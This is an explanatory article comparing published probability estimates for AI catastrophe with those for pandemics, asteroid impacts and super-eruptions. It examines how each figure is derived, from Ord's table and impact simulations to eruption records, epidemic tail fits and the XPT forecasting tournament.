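# Comparing the probability of an AI catastrophe with pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes

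## Why the comparison is made and what makes it hard

Pandemics, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions could each kill a large part of humanity, and many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could too. For about two decades, a growing number of scholars have tried to estimate and compare the probabilities of these events. The evidence is very uneven. Astronomers can track asteroids, and geologists can date old eruptions. Historians know a fair amount about past plagues, though that helps less with an engineered one. Nobody has seen an AI disaster of comparable size, and almost all the probabilities people quote for one are expert opinion.

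Unless stated otherwise, a "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, counting only people who were already alive when the five years began. In the main surveys on the subject, "extinction" means that the human population falls below 5,000, but in public argument it usually means that everyone dies.

### The comparison in public

The most famous comparison of these dangers is a single sentence that contains no number. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement is about priority, a person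 could sign it while thinking extinction by AI much less likely than a severe pandemic, since the outcome would be worse. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports Altman saying that he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI brings about some final disaster.

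Others do give a number, and one of them caused a public row in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance at more than 10% over the following ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts and adds that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that improve themselves.

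The reaction to Hubinger's figure was mostly about what sort of claim it was. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Critics replied that the two cases have nothing in common. Shendruk (2026) wrote in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data, while Hubinger's figure was "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public takes such a number from someone in Hubinger's position for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

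The figures also shifted as people passed them on. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had written of the next ten years. Wright set the new figure beside Hubinger's older estimate of about 80%, which was for "existential risk from AI", a broader event over a different period. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

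### Why anyone wants the number

The case for estimating these probabilities is that effort is limited and the stakes are large enough for small differences to matter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one thousandth of everyone alive. If an asteroid had one chance in a million of killing everybody, removing that danger completely would save about eight thousand lives in expectation. Anyone who divides money or researchers between the two risks is implicitly relying on a ratio like this.

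Probability alone doesn't settle how to divide funding among these hazards, since a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can be a worse use of money than a small one with a known remedy. Harford (2026) makes a related complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes would supply it. The forecast might have been accurate and still not have helped them. He also suspects that talk of p(doom) draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. That is a reason to compare the hazards properly, since a probability for AI alone doesn't show what attention to AI displaces.

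### What kind of number it is

Much of the September dispute arose because "probability" has two meanings. It can be a **frequency**, the share of cases in which something happens. If 3 of every 1,000 houses in a town burn down each year, the yearly chance of a house burning down is 0.3%. It can also be a **degree of belief**, how strongly someone expects something that will happen once or not at all, such as a given candidate's victory in the next election. Both kinds follow the same arithmetic and are written the same way. The Boeing comparison works because readers take the number as a frequency. Inside an AI laboratory, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

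Uncertainty can come from randomness or from ignorance. Before someone throws a die, the chance of a six is one in six because of randomness, and no amount of study will change it. Once the die has landed under a cup, the chance is still one in six for anyone who hasn't looked, but now because of ignorance, and lifting the cup removes it. Uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, so estimates should change as people learn more, but not without a reason. In a 2019 interview quoted in Aird's (2020) database of published estimates, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, put the loss from failures of alignment at about 10% of the future's expected value. He said he had made the number up and added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

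Where records exist, an estimate usually starts from a **base rate**, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. If 200 of 1,000 new restaurants close within a year, 20% is a sensible first guess for a new restaurant when nothing else is known about it. For natural hazards, the base rate is often given as a **return period**, the average time between events of at least a given size. A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The chance of at least one such flood in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is below 100% because some centuries have two or three such floods and others have none. For very rare events, the chance per century is approximately 100 years divided by the return period, so a return period of a million years gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

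As critics point out, extinction by AI has no return period and no agreed set of similar cases. Its probability therefore can't be a frequency and must be a degree of belief, but some degrees of belief are still better than others. Some doctors and weather forecasters, for example, are reliably better than their colleagues at judging probabilities. For AI, it is hard to find out whose judgments are better.

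### Ord's table

Most later writers start from the comparison in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a table of his own probabilities for a range of dangers over the next hundred years. Each probability is for an "existential catastrophe", which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Aird lists the figures row by row, and *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with Ord by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), confirms them.

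| Hazard | Ord's probability by 2120 | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | Two judgments multiplied together; no past cases |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | Known weapons programmes and laboratory leaks; an argument about intent |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | Past epidemics and the survival of the species, adjusted for modern conditions |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | about 1 in 10,000 | The geological record; a judgment about what civilisation could survive |
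| Asteroids and comets | about 1 in 1,000,000 | Surveys of orbits; a similar judgment about survival |

Ord's total for all causes, including several that the table above leaves out, is 1 in 6.

One argument sets an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural hazards together, including undiscovered ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must have been far lower. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall formally calculated a bound from the longer record of the genus *Homo* and found a risk of less than 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), includes this figure with a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum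 that early humans did not depend on a fragile global economy. Ord concedes that the argument fits pandemics less well because conditions have changed. People now travel more and live closer together, but they also have antibiotics and know what germs are. He guesses that these changes roughly cancel out.

He gives a figure for engineered pandemics more than three hundred times higher than for natural ones because of intent. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult could aim to kill. That is a good reason for a higher number, but it gives little basis for deciding how much higher, and other people who accept it have reached different figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biological warfare and terrorism, as Aird records it, is about 1 in 5,000 per century.

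The 10% in the AI row is the product of two of Ord's beliefs. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Splitting the estimate helps critics see where they disagree, but neither probability is based on frequency data.

Some parts of Ord's ranking change when other estimates are used. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put the AI risk at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, though he considered only one of the ways AI might do harm and warned against taking the number seriously. That is 200 times lower than Ord's figure but still 500 times higher than Ord's figure for asteroids. Fodor put the risk of extinction by engineered pandemic at about 1 in 500,000, which would move that hazard from second place to well below natural pandemics. The order at the bottom of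 the table is uncertain too. A 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, also in Aird's database, defined the event much as Ord did but rated supervolcanoes about four times *less* dangerous than asteroids over a century, while Ord rates them a hundred times more dangerous.

Ord said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low and that he meant to show the right order of magnitude. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird found this surprisingly confident, and the differences among rival estimates support his view. The table also reflects Ord's views at the time he made it. According to the abstract of his 2024 lecture *The Precipice revisited*, he by then thought the risk from climate change was falling and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

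### What a common footing needs

Probabilities for different hazards are fully comparable only if they describe the same event, but logic sometimes allows a partial comparison when they don't. Harford reports on a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing forecasters, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of various sizes. The forecasts gave a less than 5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then. Hubinger thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone by 2036. If that happened, a billion people would certainly have died by 2050, so his estimate contradicts the forecast of less than 5%. If his estimate had been lower than that forecast, it would have been impossible to tell whether the two disagreed.

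The estimates must also use the same scale and cover the same period to be comparable. Ord and Hubinger both estimate about 10%, but Ord's estimate covers a century and Hubinger's covers a decade. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% per century is about 1% per decade, and 10% per decade is about 65% per century. That assumption is fair for asteroids but poor for AI, because most of the danger from AI may fall in the few years around some technical advance. Asking about the same years from the start is safer than converting afterwards.

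Lastly, the comparison needs **some shared test of whoever supplies the numbers**. The usual test is **calibration**, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster calls fifty things 10% likely, about five should happen. Harford notes that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. The method also fails for probabilities like 1 in 10,000, because checking them would take tens of thousands of comparable questions. A reader of Aird's commentary suggested testing Ord on other events and hoping that the result carries over. Organisers of expert panels do this with **seed questions**, whose answers they know or soon will. They might ask biologists how many laboratory infections a certain register recorded last year, and use the replies to decide how far to trust the same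 people on the **target question**, whose answer nobody knows, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050.

Using a panel also requires **pooling**, or combining several people's probabilities into one, and the result depends on the method. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, while the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1 in 100. In **structured elicitation**, organisers fix choices such as the pooling method in advance and document them. Adding experts does not always add evidence. Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19% median from a survey at a 2008 conference on global risks, but Aird warns that many people who make these estimates have read one another's.

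Ord's table uses a common scale and period for every hazard. It is also fairly consistent about the event being estimated, since one definition governs every row, but the definition fits some rows better than others. Humanity's record of survival limits how high the risk of extinction can be, but it is much weaker evidence about collapse or dystopia. Aird could not tell whether "unaligned AI" included deliberate misuse of obedient systems, which would change what the 1 in 10 means. An existential catastrophe is also much rarer than a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, so the table cannot be used to rank disasters that humanity would survive. The table also includes no test of Ord's accuracy as a forecaster, so a reader who doubts his 1 in 10 has no score to check. His numbers are one careful person's beliefs, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) at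 least put the same questions about several hazards to many people.

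## Where the natural-hazard probabilities come from

The natural-hazard figures are the part of Ord's table that readers can check against physical evidence. Each depends on how often an event of a given size happens and how much of humanity it would kill. Scientists know the frequency fairly well for asteroids, to within a factor of about three either way for the largest eruptions, and rather poorly for pandemics. They have very little evidence about what share of people would die, because no asteroid or eruption of the relevant size has struck a modern society.

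### Asteroids

Astronomers have not found all the near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to our planet, so they estimate how many exist and how often a typical one hits. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) did this for objects at least 140 metres wide, which can devastate a region and, at the largest sizes, the whole planet. They generated five million imaginary objects from a published model of the population and used a NASA trajectory service to follow each for 150 years. Three hit the Earth in those 750 million object-years, which gives each object a yearly chance of impact of about 4 in a billion.

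The number of real objects must also be estimated. Surveys had found 10,502 by the middle of 2023, and three studies put the share found at 38%, 47% and 55%. Nugent and colleagues used the average of these shares to infer a total of about 22,800. Multiplying that total by each object's yearly chance of impact gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or one about every 11,000 years.

This estimate rests on only three hits. Two would have given 6 × 10⁻⁵, and four 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The simulation was a one-semester project for six undergraduates, but it still took about 780 hours of computing. Other methods give similar answers. Two other recent estimates are both 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the figures that Nugent and colleagues list from 1941 onwards all lie between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

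Objects over a kilometre wide are much rarer, making up less than about 5% of those over 140 metres. If something over 140 metres hits every 25,000 years, as the two lower estimates imply, a kilometre-wide object hits at most once in 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of the kilometre-wide objects, and no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting us. Counting only the undiscovered 5% lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000 for the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Ord, gives 1 in 120,000.

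The estimated probability of an asteroid impact changes as astronomers make more observations. In early 2025, a few weeks after the asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered, they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, but later observations reduced it to almost nothing. Early observations leave an asteroid's orbit uncertain, so its possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long strip, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. Suppose that share is 1%. If new observations cut the strip to a third of its length and the Earth is still inside it, the share rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path is the same. After another cut, the Earth will probably lie outside the strip, and the probability will fall to almost nothing. In most such cases, a sound method should therefore produce a rise followed by a fall.

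Nugent and colleagues also compare the impact rate with more familiar dangers. Over an average lifetime of 71 years, the chance of an object over 140 metres hitting Earth is about 1 in 155. An American's lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, on the figures they use, is about 1 in 16,000. The comparison is easy to misread because the first number is for an impact anywhere on the planet and the second is for something that happens to one particular person. An impact of 140 to 200 metres in mid-ocean might kill nobody, while the largest could threaten everyone. Nugent and colleagues decline to average over that range because an average would hide the rare impacts that matter most.

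The estimates have a gap for comets from the outer solar system, whose numbers astronomers know less well. These comets can travel three times as fast as a typical asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass. Even so, estimates of how many people an impact would kill are much weaker than estimates of how often impacts happen. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) assumes that everybody in the map cell where the asteroid lands dies at once, whatever the asteroid's size or speed. This works as a quick first estimate of local losses, but it can't represent the danger from a very large impact, where dust would block sunlight and make crops fail on every continent.

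### Supervolcanoes

Volcanologists measure an explosive eruption by its magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. Each whole step up means ten times as much material. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it erupts at least a trillion tonnes. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often these happen from a database of 1,379 eruptions over the past 100,000 years. Most of the work went into correcting for two faults in the database.

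One fault in the eruption records is that far too many magnitudes are whole numbers, partly because volcanologists seem to round them. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5, so that such rounding would not move an eruption into the wrong bin. Sheldrake and Caricchi, who used the same database with bins that start at whole numbers, had estimated the return period for magnitude 7 at about 420 years. Rougier and colleagues estimate 1,200 years and suspect that the bins explain part of the difference.

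The record's other fault is that it misses more eruptions the further back it goes, because erosion and later deposits hide old ones. For each eruption size, the team plotted the running total of eruptions against time, judged by eye when the record became complete, and discarded everything older. For most sizes, this left roughly the last 2,000 years.

For eruptions of magnitude 7.5 and above, the team kept the full 100,000 years of records because a shorter period would have contained almost no eruptions to count. Only four recorded eruptions fall between 7.5 and 8.5. If this bin followed the smooth curve of the smaller sizes, it would contain about three times as many, so about eight eruptions may be undiscovered. The team could think of no physical reason for the dip. They treated the four as a minimum, allowed for up to two eruptions wrongly placed in the bin below, and fitted one curve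 to all sizes. This gave a return period for super-eruptions of **17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000**.

The estimate by Rougier and colleagues was a large revision. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, had used 42 super-eruptions from the past 36 million years, and their rates correspond to a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Many eruptions over that span must have left no trace we can find, so the true return period is probably shorter than theirs. However, Mason and colleagues used only super-eruptions, while Rougier and colleagues also used smaller eruptions to compensate for having so few large ones. Extending their curve to super-eruptions is justified if these are larger versions of the same process, but not if they have a mechanism of their own.

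Later work has checked the curve at smaller sizes. Large eruptions throw sulphur into the stratosphere, and some of it settles on Antarctica, leaving a spike of sulphate in the ice. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted 678 spikes of the size they associate with magnitude 6.5 or more. That is 3.4 per thousand years, compared with 2.75 (interval 1.6 to 4.3) from Rougier's curve. At magnitude 7 they report 0.78 per thousand years, compared with Rougier's 0.8. The match at magnitude 7 is less secure, because their abstract lists only 75 such eruptions in 200,000 years, or about 0.4 per thousand. The abstract may have taken its count from a higher threshold, for which the main text gives 76. The spikes accumulate at a nearly constant rate through two ice ages, which supports the steady rate that Rougier's method assumes.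 The study gives no rate for magnitude 8.

The ice also shows that eruptions of equal magnitude can release very different amounts of sulphur. Magnitude measures the mass of rock erupted, but it is the sulphur that cools the climate. Samalas in 1257 and Tambora in 1815 both had a magnitude of 7.0, but Samalas emitted about twice as much sulphur dioxide. Toba in Indonesia, at magnitude 9.1, was the largest known eruption of the past 100,000 years, yet the largest sulphur spike that could be Toba's ranks only sixteenth in the core. The return period for eruptions of a given magnitude is therefore a poor guide to how often eruptions will cause a given loss of harvests.

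### Pandemics

The record of past epidemics consists of chronicles, parish registers and later scholars' guesses. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, because a few enormous plagues account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so adding the tallest person in the country to a group of a thousand hardly changes the average.

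In Cirillo and Taleb's model, the chance that a large epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), where ξ measures how heavy the tail is. They estimate ξ at 1.62, which means that an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. When ξ is above 1, the formula has an infinite mean, and an average of past data is unreliable because the next event may be far larger. Since an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb rescale the death tolls so that the whole world population, 7.7 billion, corresponds to infinity. They fit the curve on that scale and then convert back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the model gives a mean toll of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record, because it accounts for disasters that could happen but haven't yet.

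This fit implies a chance of roughly 1.3% per century that an epidemic kills more than a tenth of the people now alive. About 25 of the 72 epidemics passed 200,000 deaths, or around one per century, and the fitted curve gives each epidemic above that threshold about a 1.3% chance of killing that many. Shifting ξ by its standard error of 0.52 in either direction changes the estimate to about 0.2% or 3%. This range leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the calculation uses raw death tolls and ignores the five-year limit in the definition of a catastrophe. The Antonine plague, for example, lasted fifteen years (165 to 180) and counts as 7.5 million deaths, although it killed 3.7% of humanity, equivalent to about 283 million people today.

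Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same data and finds that a log-normal curve, which does not have a heavy tail, fits about equally well. The two curves are close together over the range of past epidemics, but the heavy-tailed one gives higher probabilities at the extreme. The forecast for a plague that kills a tenth of humanity therefore depends on which curve is used, and the data are not enough to choose between them.

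The death tolls are also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb's result held when they randomly altered every toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times. But estimates can differ by far more than that, even for a recent and well-studied pandemic: ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that they range from 17.4 million to 100 million for the 1918 influenza. Older epidemics may be missing from the record. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (2025) draws on 5,338 Chinese records that mention epidemics, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty. According to the paper, the increase after 1400 may partly reflect better record-keeping.

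Even a perfect record of past epidemics would describe a process that keeps changing. Many new diseases begin with a spillover, in which a germ passes from an animal to a person, and the rate of spillovers depends on how people farm, hunt and clear land. Volcanologists could use ice to check whether eruptions come at a steady rate, but the rate of epidemics and the quality of their records have changed together, which makes the two changes hard to separate. ÓhÉigeartaigh even classes natural pandemics among the threats linked to human activity, because their spread depends so much on human contact.

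The historical record doesn't cover engineered pathogens, and extending its curve can't help us estimate their probability because they depend on human intent. There is some evidence about motive and means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon from anthrax, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that are built from mirror-image molecules and that immune systems might fail to stop. Since neither fact gives us a rate, ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion that robust likelihoods are impossible to estimate here makes engineered pandemics more like AI than asteroids in this respect.

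The rates above look like this on a common scale of one century:

| Event | Chance per century | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object over 140 m hits the Earth | 0.9% | 0.1% to 5% | Estimates since 1941, listed by Nugent and colleagues |
| Object over 1 km hits the Earth | about 1 in 120,000 | not given | ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Ord |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 or more | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.9% | 95% interval of Rougier and colleagues |
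| Natural epidemic kills over 10% of humanity | about 1.3% | 0.2% to 3% | Rough calculation from the fit of Cirillo and Taleb |

The first three rows of the table count physical events, most of which would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Only the last row counts deaths, so the table is not a ranking of catastrophes.

### The bound from human survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction from how long humanity has survived. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

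Suppose we reject any annual extinction rate μ that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving for the t years it has existed. Then μ can be at most ln 10 ÷ t, or about 2.3 ÷ t. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. Using the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives the figure people usually quote, 1 in 870,000. A more cautious test would reject only rates that gave us less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, which raises the limits to 1 in 14,000 for the species and 1 in 140,000 for the genus. The commonly quoted figure is the lowest of these limits because it uses the longer record and the less cautious test. Counting the genus's survival as our own is also a little generous, since several of its species, including the Neanderthals, died out.

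Ord's figures for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes add up to about 1 in 5,000 per century, which is above the bound of roughly 1 in 8,700. The two are compatible because the bound covers only extinction, while Ord also counts permanent collapses of civilization that the species could survive.

Survivorship could bias these limits, because only a species that survived can study its own record, and it will find a history without extinction however dangerous the world is. The paper models this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing language or writing, before they could examine their past. If that step comes by chance, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even when the step is extremely improbable. They rise so little because, in a very dangerous world, the few species to pass the step would have done so early, before something killed them,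 and would look back on about a thousand years of history rather than the hundreds of thousands we see.

The argument fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because then nobody could arrive early and our long survival record would be uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. That seems right, but it rests on a judgment about how intelligence develops rather than on fossil evidence.

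Seth Baum objects that early humans faced these hazards without depending on a complex economy as we do, and this objection is harder to answer. The bound applies to the present only if the risk has stayed the same or fallen since the Stone Age. People today have better technology and live in more places, which should help. But they also depend on a few staple crops and long supply chains, and a volcanic winter that foragers could have waited out might do more damage to a society like ours. The paper that derives the bound restricts it to risks that have not grown, and mentions natural diseases that modern technology helps to spread as a borderline case.

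Humanity's survival is hardly any evidence of how often catastrophes kill a tenth of the population, because our ancestors could have lived through dozens of such catastrophes and left the same fossils.

### From events to deaths

Ord's probabilities include a judgment, which no record supports, about how often each kind of event would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Dividing his probabilities by the event rates gives the fraction he implies for each. His 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, divided by the 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide object, implies that about one such impact in eight would do so. His 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, divided by Rougier's rate, implies about one super-eruption in sixty.

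The limited evidence about eruptions has become more reassuring. Researchers once thought that the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer findings make this unlikely. According to the University of St Andrews' *New research precisely dates one of Earth's largest known super-eruptions*, the Los Chocoyos eruption in Guatemala 79,500 years ago severely disrupted the climate, but temperatures recovered within decades. This is evidence against a volcanic ice age, but weaker evidence against famine, because a few failed harvests in a row could kill a great many people long before the climate recovered. The lack of recent super-eruptions limits what anyone can know about the risk, according to *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact*.

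Volcanologists have met the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and some of them handle it with structured elicitation. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, traces the practice to a fiasco on Guadeloupe in 1976, when the authorities evacuated a large population for months ahead of an eruption that never came, while the scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed that volcanologists use the Classical Model, Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts by their performance on seed questions. They soon had a chance to try it, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, an island of about 80 square kilometres, became active in July 1995 after 400 quiet years.

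The team wrote its seed questions hastily in the first weeks. One was about the share of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash), and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. For each question, an expert gave a central estimate and a range that should contain the true answer nine times in ten. Over the following decade, more than seventy scientists and technicians took part, and their scores varied widely. On the strictest setting, the best scorer's opinion counted 48,000 times as much as the worst scorer's, compared with 27 times on a milder setting. Aspinall says that stakeholders often find the milder version easier to accept, but choosing it for that reason brings the organisers' own judgment into a method whose appeal is that it weights experts by their performance.

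The calibrated experts then gave probabilities for each branch of an event tree, a diagram of what the volcano might do next. Analysts combined these with estimates of who would be in the way to produce curves showing the chance of at least a given number of deaths within six months. The curve for September 2001 appeared on the same axes as curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and it showed how far the risk would fall if officials moved the edge of the exclusion zone. This comparison of deaths across hazards was used for real decisions.

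Montserrat was a favourable case, however. The volcano was among the most closely monitored in the world, the team knew who lived where, and a pyroclastic flow kills nearly everyone in its path, so it was unusually easy to estimate how many people a given event would kill. Aspinall concedes that many scientists were unfamiliar with subjective probability and that calibration is harder to justify in volcanology than in weather forecasting. He still thinks the benefits clearly outweighed the drawbacks, because junior staff had a real say and people could give their honest opinion on life-or-death questions without defending it before politicians or the press.

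The method has since been used on a larger scale. *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes an elicitation for Kolumbo, an active submarine volcano in the Aegean Sea, with 20 seed questions and 64 target questions in 17 subject groups. Software automates much of the work, which used to involve copying dozens of questionnaires by hand. The results still depend on the assumption that experts who score well on the 20 seed questions will also judge well across all 17 subjects.

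Seismologists have used a different method. In the 1990s an American body, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), drew up guidelines for expert panels on earthquake hazards, mainly at nuclear sites. The guidelines set out four levels of effort. At the upper levels, specialists defend rival models in workshops, a separate group of assessors weighs the models, and reviewers follow the work from the start. The panel must record its reasons so that outsiders can trace how it reached each probability. Aspinall describes the experts as interacting first, after which the organisers combine their views by a simple rule, often with equal weights. A SSHAC panel can therefore explain its experts' views, whereas the Montserrat team could report how well its experts had done on questions with known answers.

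## How AI risk surveys are done and what they leave out

Most of the AI probabilities that researchers and journalists quote come from three projects: the XPT in 2022; the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month; and a series of large surveys by the research group AI Impacts. All three record opinions carefully, but their organisers asked different people about different events, and only the XPT compared several hazards.

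### The XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables list 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so she almost certainly swapped the two figures.

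Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers over four stages. The institute offered prizes for good written reasoning. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used **reciprocal scoring**. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were. This rewards people for understanding the debate but doesn't directly test anyone's own probability of catastrophe.

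These were the median answers for 2100:

| Cause | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
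| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two pathogen rows come from a one-off survey that most participants answered after the tournament. The institute left pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants debated AI for months before giving the figures in the table, but they gave their pandemic figures in a single sitting. The comparison that matters most here, between AI and pandemics, therefore mixes two procedures.

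The superforecasters' median for natural pandemics was 1% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which matches the rough calculation from past epidemics of about 1.3% per century. The match is partly luck, because the calculation had a wide margin of error. Their 0.05% for other natural causes is harder to check. The rate from Rougier and colleagues gives a super-eruption about a 0.46% chance in those 78 years, so the superforecasters must think that at most one in nine super-eruptions would kill a tenth of humanity. It is also unclear whether the 0.05% includes pandemics, which a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists among these "non-anthropogenic" causes. If so, the 0.05% contradicts the 1% for natural pathogens alone.

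AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe five to six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the chance of extinction by AI eight times as high. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other hazard. For extinction, however, the ratio between their estimates was nearly as large for nuclear weapons. According to another comment under the announcement, the experts' median for extinction by nuclear weapons was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. Both groups therefore considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although they disagreed widely about how likely either was.

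This fits another of the institute's findings, that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If some people tend to give high figures for every risk, dividing one of their answers by another partly cancels that bias. But a comparison that uses the best source for each hazard, such as a survey for AI and telescope observations for asteroids, keeps the AI respondents' full bias, whether it is upward or downward.

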